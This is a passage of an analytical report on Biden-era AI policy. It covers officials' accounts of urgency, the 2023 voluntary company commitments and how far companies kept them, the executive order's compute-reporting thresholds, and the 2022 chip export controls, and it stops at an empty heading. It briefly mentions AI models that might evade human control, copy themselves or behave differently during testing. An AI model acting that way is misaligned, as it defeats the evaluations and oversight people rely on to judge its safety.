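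Biden was vice president from 2009 to 2017, when social media became part of most Americans' lives, and Reed was his chief of staff for part of that time. When they said that "the government" had been late to act on social media, they were including an administration in which they had both served. That makes it more believable that the lesson motivated them, since people often try hard not to repeat their own mistakes. The contrast also flattered them, as people who had learned from the past and were now acting in time.

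### How urgent was it?

Zients attributed the urgency to Biden. He told Boak and O'Brien that the president had ruled out "a normal government pace" and said they must move "as fast, if not faster, than the technology itself". Prabhakar had told the AP in August that new measures would come "fast", and that this came "directly from the top". In 2024, Buchanan said on Washington AI Network that the president and his staff, including Zients, had said "very early on" that typical government speed would leave them far behind.

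The three agree closely, but they worked in the same building and may have been repeating a slogan. In July 2023, Zients told Axios almost the same thing, but as a lesson the White House had learned, without crediting Biden. By October it was being described as an instruction from the president. Biden may well have given it, and his staff may have picked up the phrase from him, but the interviews can't show who said it first.

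How officials spent their time is better evidence. In June 2023, Boak reported that top officials were meeting on AI two or three times a week and that Zients's office was preparing actions for the coming weeks. Reed also held a regular meeting on AI, according to Politico Magazine. The White House supplied the information about how often top officials met, but it did so four months before it had an executive order to promote, and agency officials would have known if the information was false.

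The president's own involvement is harder to measure. Boak and O'Brien counted two Cabinet meetings and two meetings of his science advisory council that dealt with AI. Four meetings over several months don't suggest that AI dominated his agenda. Zients told Axios that Biden also raised AI in meetings on other subjects, from national security to civil rights, by asking about its implications. If so, the number of formal meetings understates his interest, but Zients is the only source for this claim.

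### The dangers they named

In interviews from 2023 onwards, the officials mostly discussed deception, fraud, discrimination and jobs. In December 2023, for example, Prabhakar told an audience that watermarking, which marks AI-generated material so people can recognise it, was part of a wider effort to prevent scams (Fortune, 2023). The officials also discussed weapons and cyberattacks, but usually in less detail.

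| When | Who | Dangers named |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zients, to Axios | Biological threats and cyberattacks; scams, loss of privacy, discrimination |
| August 2023 | Prabhakar, to the AP, in Fortune | Chatbots explaining how to build a weapon; bias, wrongful arrests, loss of privacy |
| October 2023 | Reed, to Boak and O'Brien | Fake images and cloned voices |
| June 2024 | Prabhakar, to Hendrix | Lost jobs, surveillance of workers, bias, loss of privacy |
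| June 2024 | Buchanan, to Washington AI Network | Biological weapons, malicious code, discrimination, deepfakes |
| After leaving office | Reed, to Sidecar | Loss of trust, addictive products, lost jobs; weapons and cyberattacks as "theoretical downsides" |

Loss of human control over AI does not appear in the table, although it was the danger in the film and had been a public controversy for months. In a talk that March, Harris had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. But by his own account, he used his time with Biden to talk about misinformation. When NPR's interviewer asked whether he shared the researchers' view, he did not answer directly, saying that the stakes were incredibly high but that he didn't want to alarm people.

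Reed has given different answers about the more distant dangers. When Politico Magazine asked him in 2023 whether present or future harms kept him awake, he said he lost sleep over both. In the Sidecar interview, he said people could lose sleep over weapons, engineered pandemics and cyberattacks if they wanted to, but in the near term he worried more about people falling into the same ruts as they had with social media. By then he was working for an organisation that protects children, and his emphasis suited that job. The two answers are compatible, since he could worry about both kinds of harm and still rank them.

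Officials may have had several reasons to say little about loss of control. Some probably thought it unlikely, or too far off to need a policy. Others may have thought the public would understand a faked phone call from a grandchild more readily than a machine escaping its makers. Prabhakar preferred to compare AI with medicine before clinical trials, when people could sell a powder that might cure or kill the buyer. The comparison implies that AI is safe enough to use once properly tested. It works well for biased or unreliable systems, but less well for systems that might behave differently during testing.

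The official documents covered a broader range of risks than the interviews did. In its summary of the chief executives' visit in May 2023, the White House (2023) said Biden and Harris had raised "both the current and potential risks" to individuals, society and national security. The order also covered models that might evade human control, so someone in the government was considering dangers that Zients, Prabhakar and Reed seldom mentioned to journalists. A fake of the president is a much better explanation for the rules on watermarking than for the use of a Cold War law to obtain safety test results, and the interviews alone give a poor idea of why the order required reports on the largest models.

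### Whether the stories fit together

These events could all have happened, and their order makes sense. Biden saw ChatGPT in late March, Reed met Harris's group that spring, the chief executives came in May, and the president met the critics in June. Prabhakar and Buchanan were talking about what influenced Biden, while Reed's meeting with Harris is evidence about what influenced Reed.

Prabhakar chose a demonstration she gave, Reed chose a meeting with a group he had helped to found, and Buchanan chose a remark he heard the president make. This may be because people can describe in detail only what they saw, and because journalists who interview a science adviser will ask about science advice. The choice of turning point therefore depends heavily on who is speaking, and the three accounts don't establish three separate causes.

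The officials also differ on when AI became a priority. On 12 June 2024, Prabhakar told Hendrix that it had become a very significant priority for Biden and Harris in 2023, when chatbots and image generators put the technology "right smack in front of us". In a podcast dated a week later, Buchanan said it had been a priority "since 2021". They could both be right if Buchanan meant the small group of staff who had formed their views by then and Prabhakar meant the president. Reed's account to Sidecar supports this reading. He said a few people had worried about AI beforehand, mainly for national security reasons, but "most of us didn't see it coming".

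If so, the release of ChatGPT probably mattered more than any of the scenes the officials describe. It gave Prabhakar something to demonstrate and Biden a reason to watch. It also made Harris's warnings more pressing and led many more people in the White House to listen to the staff who were already worried. By the middle of 2023, the Senate majority leader was planning legislation and the European Union was far along in writing its own law. Even if nobody had shown Biden a song about a border dispute, that pressure would very likely have led the White House to produce some policy on AI that year, though perhaps a later or narrower one.

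## How do officials explain the choice of voluntary commitments first and an executive order second?

Officials say the sequence followed from what each measure required. Companies could make promises within weeks, an executive order took months to write, and new legal powers had to come from a Congress that had just failed to pass a privacy law. Documents from 2023 support most of this account. But the White House was already drafting the order when the companies made their promises, and lack of time doesn't explain why it never set up a way to check whether the companies kept those promises.

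### From the May meeting to the July announcement

On 4 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google met Vice President Harris and nine other senior officials at the White House. Officials say the administration asked the four executives to return with ideas within about a month, and that Reed's office then put together a text with the companies. Buchanan did not mention a deadline in his account to Washington AI Network. He said Biden and Harris invited the executives "to talk about the need for voluntary commitments", staff worked on the commitments with them, and the companies "came back in July" with the result.

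The White House's (2023) summary of the meeting, published that day, mentions neither a deadline nor a plan for commitments. The only agreement it records is that the executives would "continue engaging with the Administration". Officials may have made the request privately, since they had little reason to announce a negotiation that could still fail. The summary lists three subjects of discussion: openness about AI systems, ways to evaluate them, and protection against attackers. All three reappeared in the July text, so the meeting probably set the agenda for it.

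The companies also helped set the agenda. According to the White House fact sheet of 21 July, officials held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. By then Amazon, Inflection and Meta had joined the original four. Eleven weeks had passed since the May meeting, so "a month" can only refer to the time the executives had to offer their first ideas.

If the companies proposed most of the voluntary commitments, the list probably reflects what they were already doing or planned to do, but if officials did, the companies may have accepted some things they would otherwise have avoided. Buchanan's account is consistent with both, and he credited civil society groups with one item, the reports that companies publish about new models. Nobody has published the drafts, which would show what each side added or removed.

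Critics at the time suspected that the companies had too much influence. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, said in NPR's *White House and big tech companies release commitments* that technology executives should be part of the conversation but "should not be leading" it. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, thought established firms could shape such rules to their own advantage while newcomers had no say. The White House had also been holding listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders, who were not parties to the agreement.

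### What the companies promised

The White House published the companies' eight promises in a short document. Most of the promises describe a worthwhile activity but set no standard for how much of it would be enough.

| Promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Test new models, partly with outside experts | Who the experts are, and what result should stop a release |
| Work towards sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | What to share, and when |
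| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | What counts as "appropriately secure" |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | How large the rewards should be |
| Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images | A completion date; the promise doesn't cover text |
| Publish reports on what models can and can't do | Which dangerous abilities a company may keep secret |
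| Give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks | How much research |
| Develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change | How this differs from ordinary business |

The testing promise is the most detailed. It covers biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of models to control physical systems, and the ability of a model to copy itself. Officials seldom raised the fear of losing control of AI in interviews, but the inclusion of self-copying suggests that someone involved in the drafting took it seriously.

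The text also limits promises about particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a limit that the fact sheet does not mention. The text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier, so the testing promise covered no model that the public could use on the day of the announcement. The fact sheet said that companies would test "their AI systems before their release", and Buchanan described the promise in the same broad terms a year later. The fact sheet also turned a promise to "work toward" sharing information into a promise to share it.

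None of the eight promises carried a penalty or a deadline, and the companies did not agree to report their progress to the government. Zients told NPR that the administration would "use every lever" to enforce the promises, but he didn't name any. He may have been thinking of the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A case based on a vague promise would be weak, because the commission would have to show what the company had led people to expect.

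### Speed, legal power and Congress

Officials presented the commitments as measures that could take effect while slower ones were under way. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the administration as working with companies "to take steps now" while it moved towards regulation. Several people outside government made a similar case in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, arguing that promises were quicker and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see how a rule might work before writing it.

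The order was bound to take longer because it gave work to agencies across the government, and each agency needed time to comment on what the White House wanted it to do. An official who briefed reporters the day before the signing said that the tasks had deadlines of 90 to 365 days, with the earliest for safety and security, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023). This part of the officials' explanation is convincing. The July fact sheet had already announced that an order was in development, so officials did not invent the order later to make up for the weakness of the voluntary commitments.

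They also argued that the president had little power to compel companies. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Zients said the government needed legislation to hire experts, hold companies accountable and "hardwire these actions so that they're enduring". In 2024, Buchanan told Washington AI Network that the government could not force companies to tell the public what data they had used to train their models, and lacked the authority to require more secure AI systems. He said that what the government could compel was "ultimately a congressional question".

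That argument explains why the White House did not set up a licensing system, but not why it waited until October to require reports. Biden could have invoked the Defense Production Act in May with an order limited to reporting, which would have been much shorter than the one he signed. Officials may have preferred to put all their AI measures into one document, or government lawyers may have needed time to decide whether the Act could support a reporting requirement.

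Buchanan told his interviewer that the administration was using its executive powers "to the fullest", but the lawyers would have had reason to hesitate. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Defense Production Act for tangible shortages and production crises, and that parts of Biden's order went beyond his authority. No court had ruled on the question when Trump revoked the order.

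Trump has also relied on voluntary cooperation. His Executive Order 14409, signed in 2026, expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing or approval before release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump had different political aims and faced much more capable models, so his choice is modest evidence that a president acting without Congress finds it easier to request cooperation than to require it, though he may simply have preferred light regulation.

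Tim Wu, who advised the White House on technology and competition, has cited the failure of a privacy bill as another reason not to wait for Congress. A House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. Opponents objected that it would override stronger state laws, particularly California's, and it never reached a vote of the full House. If a bill with that much bipartisan support could fail, a law on a technology that most members had only just noticed must have seemed a long way off.

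Wu left the White House in January 2023, before the chief executives' visit, so his account is better evidence of the mood among technology staff than of the decision itself. His former colleagues were more hopeful about Congress in public. Zients called for legislation the same week he announced the commitments, and the commitments document describes itself as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Officials could sincerely have asked for a law while doubting that they would get one.

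Tech Policy Press' *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* argues that the administration's choice made a law less likely, because executive action used up time and political capital that could have gone into legislation and gave members of Congress an excuse to do nothing. The privacy bill is some evidence against this, since it failed when there was no executive order to use as an excuse. Still, a member who wanted to avoid a difficult vote in late 2023 could point to 15 companies' promises and a long presidential order.

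### The charge that the commitments were toothless

Journalists noticed at once that the commitments lacked enforcement. In July 2023, O'Brien and Miller reported in the Associated Press article *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. NPR found no outline of how the White House would respond if a company broke its commitments, and could name only one example of the outside testing, a hacking convention in Las Vegas that August.

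Officials largely conceded the criticism of the voluntary commitments but replied that this was what could be done in a month. Zients told NPR at the time that the commitments were "a good start, but it's just a start". This is a fair answer to critics who expected penalties, which would have required a law however long the negotiations lasted. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about monitoring, because the companies could have promised to publish a progress report after six months, and that promise would have taken little time to draft.

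The White House also had later chances to add a requirement for progress reports, when eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024, a year after the first announcement. Officials revised the document between the first two rounds. The September version covers models more powerful than the best model each company had already produced, rather than models beyond the whole industry's frontier, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The change made sense because few of the new signatories were likely to overtake GPT-4. It also shows that officials could reopen the text when they saw a problem, but they did not require progress reports when they did so.

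Instead, outsiders had to check whether companies had kept their promises by asking the companies' press offices. In December 2024, nearly a year and a half after the first promises, the Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon's press office for a statement on the company's progress, as part of a study of all the signatories.

### How far the companies kept their word

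Wang and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to find out whether companies kept their commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company passed a test only if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two of the researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of 480, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted evidence up to 31 December 2024, three weeks before Biden left office, so the results are close to a final report on the commitments under his administration.

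The companies' average score was 53 per cent. The four companies invited in May 2023 scored highest: OpenAI with 83 per cent, Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, but it had signed a year later than most. The seven companies in the first group averaged 69 per cent, compared with about 45 for the eight that joined in September.

Companies did best where the promise suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also advertises them. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average for this promise as 17 per cent and its results section gives 22.9, but only 17 per cent fits the company scores in the paper. The weights matter a great deal for national security because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

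Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test for sharing private information with the government, through agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to their models. About two months before those agreements, Buchanan had told Washington AI Network that companies had promised such access, which was true of at least these two.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise. The companies had agreed to publish reports on their models but not to make their other work public, and a firm might have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Other scores are probably too generous. Scores for watermarking and related methods of marking AI-generated material averaged 92 per cent, partly because companies whose AI made no audio or images passed automatically. Meta passed the test on protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although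 encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also can't show what the commitments changed because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the public cannot tell which of these things companies would have done anyway. The first seven companies may have scored high because the White House chose companies whose practices already matched the list. When Buchanan said in 2024 that "everyone can hold the companies accountable for living up to their word", he had a point about the published test reports, but outsiders had very little evidence for judging whether companies had kept most of the other promises.

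### What the order added

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) replaced trust with a legal duty to report. It directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing or intending to develop the most powerful models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of relevant safety tests. Companies could therefore no longer keep their security measures entirely to themselves, as they could under the July commitments.

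Buchanan said the order used the Defense Production Act to make sure that companies were "actually doing the safety tests", but the text is narrower. It required companies to report test results, but it did not require a particular test, set a standard that a model had to pass or give anyone the power to stop a release. A company that reported alarming results would have met its obligation, though officials would have known about the danger and the company would have had to consider how releasing the model might look later.

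Until Commerce wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the limit was a thousand times lower. Developers usually estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

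Meta's largest model of 2024 had roughly 400 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens of text, according to published figures. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a little over a third of the limit. To cross it, Meta would have needed about 42 trillion tokens for a model of that size, or about 17 trillion for one with a trillion parameters.

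The order also required owners to report any cluster of machines that could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, provided that the connections between them were fast enough. At full speed, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In practice it would take about a month, because developers seldom get more than about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed.

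No publicly known model had crossed the order's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first to do so was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first to pass 10<sup>25</sup>, and more than 30 models had done so by June 2025. A limit ten times lower than the order's, like the one in the European Union's AI law, would have covered many of the models that people were using during Biden's term.

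The rule may still have applied to some developers, because companies train models before releasing them and the order covered plans as well as finished products. xAI may well have had to report on Grok-3 while the order was in force, and other developers may have trained or planned models of that size without announcing them. Epoch AI can count only public models, and it has to estimate the computing power used to train many of them.

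The high limit fits the officials' claim that they wanted to get ahead of the technology. Epoch AI's median projection was that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030, so the rule would have reached many more developers if it had stayed in force.

Commerce was slow to turn the reporting requirement into a permanent rule. In January 2024 Reed convened the agency heads to review the first 90 days, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that they had completed the work due by then. That month Commerce ran a pilot survey of AI developers, according to *U.S. Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* by the law firm Baker Botts. On 11 September it proposed regular reporting. As Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting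 Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains, companies would notify the department every quarter of any model above the limit that they were training or planned to train within six months, and then answer its questions.

Although officials emphasized speed, Commerce took more than ten months after the signing to propose a lasting version of the order's main binding requirement, and it had not made that rule final when the order ended. The survey may have given officials useful information in the meantime, but the companies' answers are not public.

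### Obama's part

Days after the signing, NBC and ABC reported that Barack Obama had helped shape the policy. According to NBC's report, as summarised in The Blaze's *Biden enlisted Obama to help craft artificial intelligence strategy*, Biden and Obama discussed AI by phone in June 2023, Biden asked Obama to advise the staff, and the two talked again over lunch at the White House. Obama then kept in touch with Zients, Reed and Sullivan. Aides to both men said he had helped lay the groundwork for companies to accept testing before release.

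Much of this came from unnamed sources, but the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months* (2023) said that both men's offices had confirmed Obama's involvement. Zients gave ABC a statement calling Obama's advice "critical", as Landers and Barr reported, and told NBC that Obama had "helped really set the frame of mind" that companies could innovate and still be accountable. The conversations almost certainly took place, but their effect is less certain because the aides had an interest in giving Obama generous credit.

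The dates limit what Obama could have done. If Biden asked for his help in June, the chief executives had already visited the White House and work on the commitments was under way. Obama could have encouraged reluctant companies in the remaining weeks, and he had more time to influence the executive order. The Washington Examiner also reports that the two men spoke in 2022, when Obama had noticed advances in AI, and that Biden urged him to consult the administration. It doesn't mention any result before the following summer.

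An aide to Obama told Landers and Barr that he had pressed industry leaders on bias and discrimination as well as national security. Those concerns appear in the commitments and the order, but they had been in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights since October 2022, so their presence doesn't show that he influenced either document. Neither ABC nor the Washington Examiner named an executive he had persuaded or a provision he had changed. In his statement on the day of the signing, Obama praised the administration for securing the commitments and, in the passages the Examiner quoted, claimed no part in them.

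## How much had the White House done about powerful AI before ChatGPT?

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the White House had restricted China's access to the chips used for powerful AI and had published advice on protecting people from automated decisions. Jake Sullivan says it had also begun to plan for AGI. None of this required an American company to test, secure or report on a powerful model. The record therefore supports Ben Buchanan's claim that he and his colleagues acted early on competition with China, but not on the safety of American models.

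### Buchanan's group and its theory

The small group that Buchanan described to ChinaTalk also included Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. By his account, they all arrived believing that computing power would determine who led in AI. Besides the scaling laws, they could point to GPT-3, where a large investment in computing power had produced a more capable model.

In the summer of 2020, Buchanan argued in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* that policymakers neglected computing power because they saw it as a boring commodity, when it was "a powerful point of leverage between nations". The article's opening, which Majalla republished under the same title, presents AI as a contest between the United States and China, though it warns that talk of an arms race often outpaces the technology. Buchanan's theory was thus about power between states from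 the start. Someone could accept all of it without fearing that AI might escape human control or wanting any rules for OpenAI.

It is harder to establish what the others in the group believed, or even when each arrived. According to an author's note to a later article by Buchanan and Collins, Collins's post at the National Security Council dates to 2023. He may have held another government job before that, or Buchanan may have been naming people who joined the effort over several years.

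Staff credited Sullivan with listening to them, and Buchanan said he gave the group "a lot of rope". Sullivan's recollections fit this. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, he said he had created a new directorate for technology and national security. He credited much of the persistence to his staff, who he said would bang on his door to stop him from neglecting long-term work such as chip controls.

The controls still took most of two years. Buchanan recalled a colleague replying to him in a meeting that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory, but that they were dealing with practice. He thought some of the delay was reasonable, since the government was about to cut Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, off from a huge market. The Commerce Department issued the rules on 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT came out. As Buchanan says, the group acted before the world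 woke up, but another two months of argument between the agencies would have delayed the rules until after ChatGPT's release.

Congress had also passed the CHIPS and Science Act that summer, with $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research. Buchanan does not count the act as early AI policy, though people sometimes do. He told ChinaTalk that it was a supply-chain measure, which someone could support without believing in very powerful AI.

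### What officials said in public in 2021 and 2022

In his speeches from the time, Sullivan showed a strong interest in technology and China, but less in AI itself. In July 2021, he said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2021) that authoritarian governments had struck back against the open internet. He described the rise of Chinese companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and a Chinese network of cameras and facial recognition called "Skynet". He was concerned that rival governments would use digital technology to control people.

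He gave the more famous speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before the chip rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project*, Sullivan (2022) said that American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain technologies, but that this was no longer enough. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also argued that the restrictions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could wear down an adversary's military over time.

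That sentence was about chips. Sullivan mentioned AI elsewhere in the speech, as one of several computing technologies, alongside microelectronics and quantum systems. Computing was one of three fields he called especially important, along with biotechnology and clean energy. He said that advances in computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets were driving military modernisation, which is close to Buchanan's theory. But he did not predict that AI would improve quickly or mention any danger from American models.

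Later summaries have made the speech sound more like an AI policy. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes the "Sullivan doctrine" as an effort to stay several generations ahead of China, especially in semiconductors and artificial intelligence. That fairly describes what the policy became, but in 2022 Sullivan rejected the idea of a fixed number of generations and applied the new standard to chips.

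The Commerce Department gave its reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. It also accused China of using AI to track its citizens without regard for their rights. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that officials had cited nuclear weapons and "cryptologic modeling", meaning making and breaking codes. The rule's background section gives prominence to nuclear weapons but not to code-breaking, though signals intelligence is closely related and officials may have mentioned code-breaking in briefings.

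Some of these concerns were older than Buchanan's group. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in the same rule that it had put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its list of restricted buyers in February 2015 because it believed their machines were used in nuclear explosive activities. It added five more in 2019 over advanced computing with military ties, and seven in April 2021. The government had therefore worried about Chinese computers and bombs under three presidents, so officials are unlikely to have invented the weapons argument in 2022 as a cover for something else.

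Before 2022, export controls depended mostly on who the buyer was and what the exporter knew about the intended use. Commerce argued that this no longer worked, because China deliberately combines civilian and military research and an American seller often cannot tell which a product will be used for. The 2022 rule required a licence to send any chip above a certain performance to anyone in China, and officials would normally refuse it. The rule also covered machines for making advanced chips and restricted the help Americans could give to Chinese factories. Buchanan's theory explains this change well. If computing power in general gives a country an advantage, it makes sense to limit the whole country's supply.

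### What the chip threshold reveals

The technical definition of a restricted chip is better evidence of what the drafters were thinking about than the list of reasons. A chip came under the main 2022 control if it met two conditions:

*P* × *b* ≥ 4,800 and *I* ≥ 600

Here *P* is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works with. *I* is how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips, in gigabytes per second. Multiplying by *b* accounts for precision, since operations on longer numbers take more work.

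Nvidia's A100 was the standard chip for training large AI models at the time. According to the company's published figures, it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and exchanges data at 600 gigabytes per second. The drafters evidently chose the limits to cover this chip, since its score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 is just over the first limit and its connection speed is exactly at the second.

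AI training works well with 16-bit numbers, but simulations of nuclear explosions have traditionally used 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can accumulate. At 64 bits, the A100 performs at most about 19.5 trillion operations per second, for a score of 19.5 × 64 = 1,248, about a quarter of the limit. So it was the A100's speed at the kind of arithmetic AI uses that led to its restriction. The condition on connection speed also suits AI, because developers train large models on many chips that must constantly share results, although supercomputers for other purposes need fast connections too.

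This supports Buchanan's account of what the group cared about. So does the Commerce Department's statement in its announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), that in recent months it had already restricted individual companies' trade in chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications". Officials openly gave AI as a reason for the controls, but they described it as something the Chinese military and police were already using, and said nothing about how much more powerful it might become.

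### Whether the controls make sense without AGI

Buchanan told ChinaTalk that nobody needs to believe in AGI to support the chip controls. He said officials had justified them by what China could do with the chips before anyone considered very powerful AI, and that "everything in that justification is completely true". He called the policy "robustly good", meaning that it would be good under many assumptions about the future.

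The argument is persuasive because the government had evidence that Chinese supercomputers were being used for weapons work, and could act on it without waiting for a prediction about AI to come true. Officials who disagreed about AI could also agree on the policy, which probably helped it get through the agencies.

But a policy can have a true justification and still not be worth its drawbacks. The existing nuclear powers designed their weapons on computers far weaker than an A100, so denying China the best chips could make its weapons design slower or less efficient but could not prevent it. Officials had to weigh that benefit against lost sales, possible Chinese retaliation and years of argument with allies. Someone who believed in the scaling laws had a much stronger reason to accept these drawbacks than someone who expected AI to improve only slowly, who might have thought them too great.

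The controls' cost to Nvidia now looks low. Sullivan told The Verge, in *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, that Nvidia had warned of large losses in 2022, when it was worth less than $400 billion, and that it was now worth trillions. That growth is good evidence against the prediction that the controls would cripple the company. But most of it came from the demand for AI that followed ChatGPT, which officials could not have counted on when they wrote the rules.

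Buchanan's defence also weakens his claim to foresight. If officials could have adopted the controls for reasons unrelated to very powerful AI, the controls alone can't show that the White House expected such AI. His 2020 article shows that he expected it, and the chip threshold suggests that some of the drafters did too. It is unclear how many of the people who approved the policy shared that expectation, and how many simply wanted to slow down China's military.

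### What the officials say they got wrong

Buchanan and Sullivan both admit that the first chip threshold had a serious flaw. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could get round it by slowing the connection without changing the processor. Nvidia did this within about a month, with a version of the A100 for the Chinese market called the A800. It later did the same with the more powerful H100.

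| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score (limit 4,800) | Connection speed (limit 600) | Restricted in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

A slower connection makes it harder to train a large model, but skilled engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training the model behind its January 2025 release on about 2,000 H800s. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that the connection-speed condition "didn't make sense" and that officials "were learning as we went".

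Commerce removed that condition in October 2023 and added a measure called performance density, which Buchanan says he would have used from the beginning. Performance density is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimetres. For the A100, that is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Under the revised rule, a chip with a score as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. This stopped companies from splitting the same computing power across several smaller chips, each under the main limit, and selling those instead.

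Buchanan also regrets that the first rules omitted high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and supply it with data. A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, and Chinese companies depended on foreign suppliers for the best memory. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, more than two years after the first rules and seven weeks before Biden left office.

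The officials are less sure about the controls on chipmaking machines. The 2022 rule restricted American exports of advanced equipment, but modern chip factories also need machines made by Dutch and Japanese companies. The administration could have used the foreign direct product rule, which lets it control foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. It had used that rule for chips, but for equipment it chose to negotiate with the Netherlands and Japan. Their restrictions did not take effect until mid-2023, and Chinese factories stockpiled machines in the meantime.

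Buchanan listed equipment among the things on which he would have moved faster and more aggressively. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that he still thinks about the choice to negotiate with allies rather than coerce them, but isn't sure it was wrong. He argued that coercing allies does long-term harm, though he admitted that he could not prove it. He also said the administration had no great internal fight over this, because most officials wanted to negotiate. The two men disagree slightly. Buchanan called his own view "maximalist" and conceded that someone in Sullivan's job had to balance concerns that Buchanan did not.

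Sullivan gave other reasons why the controls fell short of the largest possible lead. A complete cut-off might have provoked China to retaliate severely, for example by restricting the rare-earth metals that American industry needs. The administration also wanted to restrict only technology with real military importance, an approach Sullivan called a "small yard, high fence". And parts of the government and the private sector disagreed about how far to go. When Trump later imposed tariffs of 145 per cent, China did retaliate by restricting rare earths, and Sullivan regards this as some evidence that his caution was justified.

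Enforcement was another weakness. Buchanan said the best argument against the policy, which he never heard at the time, was that the government couldn't carry it out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible, was chronically underfunded, and Chinese companies could buy through subsidiaries. He rejected the argument's conclusion, saying the government could and should build the capacity, but he would have strengthened enforcement from the start.

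Almost all of these admitted errors were cases of being too lenient. A critic who thought the controls were too harsh would ask whether they gave China a stronger reason to build its own chip industry. Sullivan replied to The Verge that Chinese leaders had announced this goal many years before the controls. That is true, but the controls may still have made Chinese companies and officials pursue it harder.

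### The 2022 planning exercise

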